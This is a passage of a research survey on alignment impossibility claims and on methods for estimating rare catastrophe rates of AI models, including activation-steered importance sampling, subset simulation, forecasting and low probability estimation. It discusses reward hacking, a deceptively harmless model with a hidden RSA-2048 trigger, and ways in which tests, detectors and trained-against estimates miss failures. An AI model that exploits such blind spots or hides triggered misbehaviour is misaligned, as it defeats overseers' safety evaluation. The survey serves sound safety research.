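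Nayebi proves that, for some objectives and starting beliefs, any method of communication needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/tolerance) bits, where M is the number of objectives and N is the number of agents. With ten objectives, five agents and a tolerance of 1%, that is about 1,700 bits ignoring constants, or about 200 characters of text. The bound becomes impractically large only when the number of objectives or agents is enormous. Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable therefore depends on how many separate objectives those values require.

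A stronger bound also grows with D, the number of possible states, which can be astronomical. It applies when the agents first construct shared beliefs in a particular way and no single message changes those beliefs too abruptly. Like the first bound, it shows only that some cases are hard, and typical cases may be easier. The dependence on D can disappear when the agents start with shared beliefs. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) cites a result by Scott Aaronson for two agents who begin with the same prior. For a tolerance of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, they need on the order of 200,000 messages, however many states there are.

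Nayebi also calculates that two agents with limited computing power could need more steps to agree than there are atoms in the universe, even with very loose requirements. This is an upper limit for one method, so it doesn't prove that agreement must take that long.

The result most relevant to catastrophes concerns agents who learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If two agents' beliefs differ by an amount ν, they may need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can detect the difference. This resembles the 1/ε cost, since a difference confined to rare states stays hidden until one of those states appears. Nayebi infers that with many states and finite samples, reward hacking is "globally inevitable". (Reward hacking means scoring well on an objective in a way its designers did not intend.)

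The proof shows that sampling can miss rare states, but not that a system will misbehave in them. States with a total probability below ε can't push the catastrophe rate above its target while the input distribution stays the same. They become dangerous if the system steers towards them, because its actions can then make a rare state common. Nayebi advises concentrating oversight on the safety-critical parts of the state space, which is how the server agent's operators saved labels. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a forum post about this work, treats the bounds as "rough edges" and acknowledges that nobody really knows how hard alignment is.

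### The "Alignment Trap"

A reviewer can recognise a destructive command without being able to define all destructive commands, and a learner can generalise from such judgements to cases that nobody listed. Yao (2025) overlooks this in *The Alignment Trap*, which claims that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. The argument begins with the supposed paradox that developers use machine learning because they can't list every rule, but training a safe system would require examples that only a complete list could supply.

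Some of the mathematical steps are correct. A learner needs on the order of 1/p random examples to see a disaster of probability p, as in the bounds for rare inputs. And for any finite set of test inputs, some policy passes every test but fails on other inputs. Neither fact prevents a tester from limiting the catastrophe rate with enough random examples, or a learner from using constructed examples.

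Yao's proof that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete, which makes a fast general method very unlikely, also concerns the worst case. Yao builds a policy that is safe on every input of m bits exactly when a given logical formula is always true. The proof covers error tolerances below 2^(−m), which shrinks as systems grow. It therefore doesn't support Yao's conclusion that a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ is intractable for any sufficiently complex system. From 30 bits upwards, 2^(−m) is below 10⁻⁹, so the proof doesn't apply at that tolerance. With 29 bits or fewer, a computer could try all the inputs, of which there are at most 537 million.

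Other steps assume that every function is equally likely. Yao counts 2^(2^m) yes-or-no functions on m bits, assumes that exactly one is safe and concludes that safe policies are extremely rare. With five bits there are 32 inputs and about 4.3 billion functions, so a random draw would almost never find the safe one. But a learner uses labels, and 32 of them, one for each input, identify that function exactly. Yao's conclusion depends just as much on the assumption that only one function is safe. If only one of the 32 inputs has a dangerous answer, half of all the functions are safe.

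The proof of the lower bound for the plant controller also averages over equally likely assignments of safe actions, but only to show that no learner can succeed on all of them with too few labels. This averaging doesn't imply that training picks policies at random.

Yao's argument from priors goes further and gives the set of perfectly safe policies zero weight. The term ln(1/w) is then infinite, so no finite amount of data can lead the learner to a safe policy. Yao justifies the zero weight partly by the counting argument, but one safe function among 4.3 billion has a small but nonzero weight. The proof also assumes that the risk of every other policy is above some fixed minimum. Without this assumption, a learner could choose policies that are not perfectly safe but have a catastrophe rate far below the target.

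The remaining support for a zero weight is an attempted geometric proof that safe settings of a network's parameters have no volume. Yao defines a safety margin that changes continuously with the parameters, counts a policy as safe if its margin is at least some threshold, and claims that an arbitrarily small change in the parameters can always push the margin below the threshold. This claim is false for any policy whose margin is above the threshold, because continuity implies that all sufficiently close settings are safe too. In Yao's simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met a looser safety standard, a hazard probability below 1%.

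Two further claims have only brief proof sketches. The first is that safety rules contain more information than a network can store, and the second is that training for capability generally works against safety. Each sketch assumes most of its conclusion. Even if the first claim were true, a policy with a safe default wouldn't need to store every rule.

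## Estimating failure rates too small to sample

With n random runs, a tester can't tell apart catastrophe rates that are well below 1/n. A policy that fails once in ten million inputs and one that fails once in a trillion will both almost certainly pass a test on 100,000 inputs. Several methods can measure such rates with far fewer runs than random testing needs, but each makes an assumption that random testing doesn't.

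A run here is an output that the model generates and a judge checks. If the judge is a person, fewer runs mean fewer human labels. If the judge is a catastrophe detector, people still have to label outputs to build it and measure its mistakes, however few runs the estimate takes. They also have to review its alarms, because most will be false when catastrophes are rare.

### Sampling where catastrophes are common

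Importance sampling replaces the distribution of interest, p, with a proposal distribution, q, under which catastrophes are more common, and then corrects for the change. Let h(x) be 1 if outcome x is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. After drawing k outcomes x₁, …, x_k from q, the tester estimates the catastrophe rate P as

(1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i)/q(x_i).

An outcome 1,000 times as likely under q as under p gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is correct on average as long as every catastrophe possible under p is also possible under q.

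The variance of the importance-sampling estimate is (E[h·p/q] − P²)/k, where E is the average over p. Ordinary sampling has q = p, so the variance is (P − P²)/k and the typical error, as a fraction of P, is about 1/√(kP). The best possible q produces only catastrophes, in proportion to their probabilities under p, so every ratio p/q equals P and the variance is zero. Nobody can construct this q without already knowing which outcomes are catastrophic, but a rough approximation can still greatly reduce the number of samples needed.

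In the server example, an agent with a catastrophe rate of one in a million fails on about 13% of inputs from the dangerous region. If a tester draws 500 inputs evenly from that region, about 65 of them lead to catastrophes, and each counts for 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. Averaging over all 500 draws estimates the rate to within about 12%. Testing on random inputs from everywhere would take about 75 million runs to reach the same accuracy.

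Suppose the agent also fails on a separate cluster of inputs that nobody has thought of, with a total probability of 10⁻⁵. A proposal confined to the known region misses this cluster. The tester could draw half of the 500 inputs from the ordinary distribution to give every input some chance of appearing, but 250 ordinary inputs have only a 0.25% chance of including one from the cluster. In the other 99.75% of cases, the tester would report a rate of about 10⁻⁶, with a small margin of error, when the true rate is 11 times as high. The estimate is still correct on average, because it is far too high on the rare occasions when an input from the cluster does appear.

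### An unsafe version of the model

A language model usually chooses its words at random, so a failure rate can also be defined over its possible answers to a single query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate how often a model answers a given query harmfully. They first sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful queries, none of which used a jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the queries when its 10,000 answers to each were sampled at random.

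For the proposal q, Angell and colleagues use activation steering to make a version of the same model that is more likely to give harmful answers. They average the model's internal activations over unsafe examples, subtract the average over safe ones, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model writes. If the multiple is too large, the steered model writes answers that the original would almost never give, and the estimate becomes erratic. They therefore blend the two models' probabilities at each token, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens, and tune these settings on a tenth of the queries.

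The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 10⁻⁴. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful answer.

The check is weak when the rate is low. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, the 10,000 ordinary samples used for comparison contain one harmful answer on average, and finding exactly one is compatible with any rate from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues also report an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one query to the model Phi-4, which they could not confirm or refute with their comparison samples.

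An automated judge scored the answers in these experiments. If people scored them, they would label 500 answers per query instead of up to 10,000. An unsafe version of a model might save even more labels when people check a detector. It could produce the known catastrophes they need within a few hundred outputs, whereas finding enough natural ones at a rate of one in a million takes 29 million labels. People would still have to weight each catastrophe by p/q, because the unsafe version may favour the kinds that the detector catches.

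Steering can also miss a cluster of failures, because the steering direction comes from examples of known harms and may not make other kinds of harm more common. Blending in the original model keeps the probability of every possible answer above zero, but that probability can still be tiny. If the original model has half the weight at each of 100 tokens, an answer can be as much as 2¹⁰⁰ times rarer under the blended model q than under the original model p, so it would practically never appear.

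An estimate for one query is also a poor guide to the rate for similar queries. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword each query 25 times without trying to provoke harm. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate rose from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.19 with the riskiest wording. If one user in 1,000 chose that wording, those users alone would raise the average rate to about 200 times the estimate for the original question. Estimating a catastrophe rate over the input distribution therefore requires sampling queries as well as answers.

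### Reaching a rare event in steps

Subset simulation approaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. It needs a score that shows how severe each output is, even when the output is harmless. A probability of 10⁻⁶ can then become a product of six conditional probabilities of 0.1, each of which is easy to measure:

- Run the policy on 1,000 random inputs and keep the 100 with the highest severity scores. The lowest of these scores becomes the first threshold.
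- Make small random changes to the 100 inputs, and reject any change that takes the score below the threshold. The rule for accepting changes also keeps common inputs common and rare ones rare. After 900 new runs, there are again 1,000 inputs, all above the threshold.
- Keep the top 100 of these, raise the threshold and repeat. Stop when at least a tenth of the current 1,000 inputs are catastrophic.

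The estimated failure rate is 0.1ᵏ times the catastrophic share of the final set, where k is the number of thresholds passed. Estimating a rate of 10⁻⁶ this way takes about 5,500 runs. If the runs at each step were independent, the typical error would be about 23%, which random sampling would need 18 million runs to match. The real error is larger because each new input is a modified version of an earlier one. Human judges would have to grade the severity of about 5,500 outputs instead of giving yes-or-no labels to millions.

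This method only works if severity rises gradually as inputs get closer to a catastrophic one. Suppose some catastrophes lie in an isolated pocket with a probability of 10⁻⁵, surrounded by inputs with low scores. The first 1,000 inputs have a 99% chance of missing the pocket. If they do, small changes to the highest-scoring inputs can't reach it, because the method rejects the low-scoring inputs in between. Further steps then concentrate the samples in the wrong part of the input space.

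*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies subset simulation to language models with a system called RareTrap. It needs only prompts and responses, so it also works on models whose weights are secret. Text doesn't change smoothly, so RareTrap draws 200 random numbers from bell curves and converts them into 40 points in the space where a second, "surrogate" language model represents its tokens. It then replaces each point with the nearest token. Small changes to the 200 numbers give related prompts, though the 40 tokens need not form a sentence.

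The study covered two kinds of failure, extreme repetition and very long responses, which in most tests meant at least 20,000 tokens. A program can measure both, so the estimates needed no human labels. Across ten open-weight models, RareTrap reached the target behaviour in all 40 combinations of model, surrogate and behaviour. In 16 of them, the behaviour was so common that 200 ordinary samples were enough. For GPT-5.4, RareTrap estimated a 1.3% chance of an overlong response from 1,900 runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, it estimated 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ from 3,700 runs. Random sampling would have found about one case in that many runs.

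These probabilities depend heavily on the surrogate that generates the prompts. The table gives the estimated probability of an overlong response for four of the models.

| Model tested | Model serves as its own surrogate | Surrogate is Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.545 | 0.0093 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.305 | 0.018 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.019 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 |

For Nemotron, the choice of surrogate changes the result by a factor of nearly 60. Eshra and colleagues stress that their figures compare models on the same artificial prompts and do not estimate how often users will see the behaviour. Their estimates closely matched direct sampling in the four set-ups they checked. But the smallest probability in the main results is about 2 × 10⁻⁴, and they make no claim about accuracy at much lower rates.

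### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Testers can also measure moderately rare failures and extrapolate to rarer ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the behaviour being studied. They found many queries with a probability below 1% but above zero. Much of the risk in deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they study how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. They define Q(n) as the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They measure how Q(n) rises for small n in an evaluation, then extend the trend to forecast Q(n) for the much larger n of a deployment.

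For example, suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁶, Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁵ and Q(10,000) is 10⁻⁴. If the pattern continues, Q(1,000,000) is 1%. We can therefore forecast, without running a million queries, that a deployment of that size should include about one query with at least a 1% chance of a harmful answer.

Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. According to Angell and colleagues, the 2025 study instead used the model's probability of writing one particular harmful answer as a stand-in. Angell and colleagues avoid this shortcut by estimating the probabilities with importance sampling. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded queries to forecast the highest risk among the rest, and the forecasts were accurate. The test was fairly easy, however, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and the random split probably put different wordings of the same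 question in both.

Extrapolation assumes that the riskiest queries in deployment continue the trend seen in the evaluation. Suppose one query in 100,000 includes an unusual file format that leads the model to produce a catastrophic output half the time. An evaluation with 10,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these, and extrapolating from the other queries would not account for them. A deployment with a million queries would include about ten, and about five of those would lead to catastrophic outputs.

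### Estimating a rate from the weights

Every method so far requires observing failures, or at least behaviour that leads up to them. The Alignment Research Center wants to calculate the failure rate from a network's weights instead, a problem it calls low probability estimation. Given a model M, a formally specified input distribution D and a program C that recognises catastrophic outputs, the task is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 for an input x drawn from D, even when that probability is too small to measure by sampling.

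Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose C reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the structure of M, C and D shows that the conditions are independent, the catastrophe rate is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, whereas measuring each condition separately takes about three million in total. (A million samples contain only one example of a condition on average, so a reliable estimate would need perhaps a hundred times as many, but that is still a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸.)

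This estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If some hidden cause makes all three hold together on one input in a billion, the true rate is at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. The rate of each separate condition would rise by only 0.1%, far too little to detect by sampling. The Center therefore wants to derive independence from the network's structure rather than assume it. It doesn't expect people to understand that structure. The explanation might be as large and unreadable as the network itself, and an algorithm would use it to calculate the estimate.

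The method needs no labels for individual runs, but C has to be a program. The calculation covers only what C classifies as a catastrophe, so people still have to check that C's classifications are correct.

### The matching sampling principle

The Center's central conjecture is that an estimator of this kind can always do at least as well as random sampling. Let M(c, x) now be the combined output of the model and the detector, where c is a context and x is a random input. The conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, is that every network architecture has an estimator G with the following property. For any setting of the weights, there is an explanation, no longer than a constant times the number of weights, that allows G to achieve

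E_c[(G − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))]/N

in about the time that N runs of the network would take. The right-hand side is the average squared error of a tester who takes N random samples. The contexts prevent a trick. Without them, the explanation could simply state the answer, but it is too short to list the answers for every possible context.

G must also be "mechanistic", which the Center defines only informally. A mechanistic estimator derives its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that the inputs it has tried resemble the rest. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried, and the only available explanation suggests an average output of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, because nothing in the explanation links those 100 inputs to the others.

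The Alignment Research Center also proposes a more practical version, in which a second algorithm builds the explanation during training and takes about as long as the training itself. The Center considers doubling the computation well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

Even if the principle is true, it doesn't guarantee useful estimates of very low rates. If the catastrophe rate P is below 1/(N + 1), an estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of P², which is less than the P(1 − P)/N that the principle allows. The Center hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would far outperform it on trained networks, which have more structure to use. This further conjecture is the one that matters for rare catastrophes.

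### Tests on small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared estimation methods on language models with one, two and four layers. An output counted as a "catastrophe" if the model ranked a particular token as the most likely to come next. Inputs came from eight artificial distributions in which each token was independent of the others, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model to find the true rates, then chose tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs.

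Two of the methods used importance sampling, with the model's gradients guiding the search towards inputs that made the target token more likely. The other two used activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the network's internal values or output scores and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token. The better of these two splits each set of final activations into two uncorrelated parts. Because it treats the parts as independent, it can pair every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real samples into about four billion synthetic ones.

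Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* found that importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and that the better extrapolation method was more accurate than ordinary sampling. The paper says more advanced sampling methods might have done even better, but the researchers didn't try them because they were more interested in methods that don't have to find a failing input.

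Importance sampling can fail when inputs that produce the rare output are too hard to find, which is a reason to prefer methods that don't need to find them. For example, if a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a standard 256-bit code, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular hash, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that hash as zero. Treating the hash as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

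A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), weakens the evidence that importance sampling performs best. Because many of the raw estimates were zero, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu point out that those probabilities would be unknown in practice. Without the adjustment, the importance-sampling estimates for the rarest tokens were often zero.

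Parulekar and Liu propose a method that resembles subset simulation but makes small changes to the network's final activations instead of the text. Under a roughly symmetric penalty for errors, their method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the better extrapolation method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the extrapolation method did better because it tends to overestimate. An operator worried about catastrophes would probably prefer that bias, since underestimating the risk can lead to deploying a dangerous policy.

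All these experiments concern single tokens, which a simple filter could block. A real catastrophe might involve thousands of tokens and several actions in the outside world, and real inputs don't consist of independently chosen words.

### Wide random networks

The strongest theoretical result so far applies to much simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) shows how to estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The MLPs in the paper have random weights, and their inputs follow a bell curve in every dimension.

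Cumulant propagation summarises the activations in each layer by their means, covariances and, if needed, higher-order statistics that measure departures from a bell curve. It calculates each layer's statistics from those of the layer before. For a network of width n and fixed depth, it needs on the order of nN operations to match the accuracy of N random samples, roughly n times fewer than the n²N that sampling takes. The theorem behind this comparison holds on average over random weights, and assumes that N is at least of order n² and that each unit's activation function is a polynomial.

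Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output of a network with 256 units per layer would exceed a high threshold. They gave their method about as much computation as drawing 5,695 random samples. Its typical error stayed below 30% for probabilities around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, 100 times lower than one in 5,695. Random sampling would need about six million samples to do as well. The method remained better than every alternative they tried down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

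The advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper. In networks with two hidden layers, the best versions estimated average outputs about 1,000 times as efficiently as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight, tracking more statistics eventually made them worse than sampling. These comparisons are based on counts of arithmetic operations, and the current software takes longer than those counts suggest. The method also needs a mathematical formula for the input distribution, which nobody has for the requests that people send to a chatbot.

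The more serious limitation is that training makes weights far from random. A trained network might respond very differently to a few inputs without noticeably changing the overall statistics of its activations. Suppose one activation follows a bell curve, except that on one input in a million it is ten standard deviations above average. This raises its variance by only about 0.01%. An estimator that tracked only means and covariances would put the probability of such a value at about 10⁻²³ instead of 10⁻⁶. Like the sampling methods, it would miss a separate cluster of failures.

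Estimating layer by layer can also miss how values depend on one another. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a network that calculates a complicated, random-looking bit from its input, calculates the same bit again in the next layer, and checks whether the two agree. They always agree, but an estimator that doesn't record how the first bit was calculated treats the two as independent random bits and puts the probability of agreement at 50%.

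### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who worked at the Center for a year, doubts that the programme will succeed. His forum post *Low Probability Estimation* argues that even a perfect understanding of the model would not include some facts about its inputs. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary *and* extremely unkind, and that each property appears twice in 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the catastrophe rate is 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, it is 2 × 10⁻⁴, 25 million times as high. The correlation depends on the people who write prompts, and the model's weights may contain no information about it.

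Matolcsi says the Center accepts this. It aims only to estimate the probability as well as the model could, so the estimate should reflect the correlation if the weights encode it. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but thinks it makes the method much less useful for predicting accidental failures, because a model's weights probably contain no information about how often users will trigger them.

The Alignment Research Center is mainly concerned with deliberate failures. It argues that catastrophic actions are usually too complex for a harmless model to take by accident. A model that only pretends to be harmless would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity, so its catastrophe rate on test inputs would be far higher than a harmless model's, even if it were tiny. Even a very inaccurate estimate could therefore be enough to distinguish the two models.

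Matolcsi's next objection concerns triggers that no test distribution is likely to contain. In Christiano's example, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen because it is extremely hard to factor. Someone may eventually publish the factors, and the model can easily check them by multiplying. Any distribution testers can construct beforehand gives the right factors negligible probability. Even a perfect estimate of the catastrophe rate on that distribution would be practically zero, and so would any training signal based on it.

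The Alignment Research Center acknowledges the problem and wants its methods to handle distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from. For instance, the correct factors of RSA-2048 are a well-defined input, even if nobody can write them down. An estimator that works from structure could in principle calculate what a model would do with that input. Matolcsi replies that nobody has yet proposed a way to do this.

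Some failure rates are also computationally hard to calculate. Suppose a model acts catastrophically only on inputs that satisfy a logical formula with many clauses. No known method can, for every such formula, quickly count the inputs that satisfy it. Alignment Research Center replies that the estimate only has to use the information that went into choosing the formula. If the formula was chosen at random, the average over random formulas is a sensible estimate. With 100 clauses that each rule out one in eight combinations of three features, that average is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, about 1.6 in a million. If training produced the formula *because* certain inputs satisfy it, the training process contained evidence of this, which an estimator that followed the process could use.

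Matolcsi's greatest doubt is whether the estimates can work at all for realistic behaviour. An example is estimating how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random dictionary words, to write at least 100 words ending in a death threat. Countless unlikely stories could have that ending, and Matolcsi sees no way to add up their probabilities. The Center again gives its usual answer, that it needs only as much information as the model or its training process contains. Matolcsi spent a year trying to understand what that means and still can't explain it. The result for random networks doesn't resolve this doubt, because those networks have no learned behaviour to estimate.

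### Training against the estimate

An estimate might be useful for training even if it is a poor measure of the true rate. If it varies smoothly with the model's weights, gradient descent can lower it. Training this way with importance sampling offers little new because, as Wu and Hilton explain, it amounts to adversarial training. Estimates based on activations don't require finding an input that makes the model fail, so training on them could in principle reduce failures that no search would uncover.

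The Alignment Research Center describes a simple version. A red team chooses the mean and covariance of a distribution of inputs to raise the estimated catastrophe rate, and training then changes the model to lower it. An event with a probability of one in a billion, which a model may never encounter in ordinary training, would contribute to every training step.

The demonstrations that Wu and colleagues describe are small and don't involve catastrophes. In 2022, Fischer and colleagues used a related method to train small models on tasks such as MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues used their own estimates to train a network with eight units per layer to imitate a random network with 16. This worked, but took slightly more computation than ordinary training. They suspect the estimates became less accurate as training made the weights less random. They suggest fixing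 this by treating the weights as a learned structure plus a random remainder, but haven't yet developed the idea.

Matolcsi considers this use more promising than forecasting and thinks that much simpler tools than the Center's might already help. But training could lower the estimate without making the model safer. In the network that calculates the same bit twice, the estimator is wrong because it doesn't account for a dependence between layers. Training that rewards low estimates could create such dependences, just as training against a catastrophe detector can leave the failures that the detector misses.

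An estimate that developers have trained against is therefore weak evidence that the finished model is safe. They would need a check not used in training, such as a zero-failure test on fresh random inputs, which again takes three million runs for a target failure rate of one in a million.
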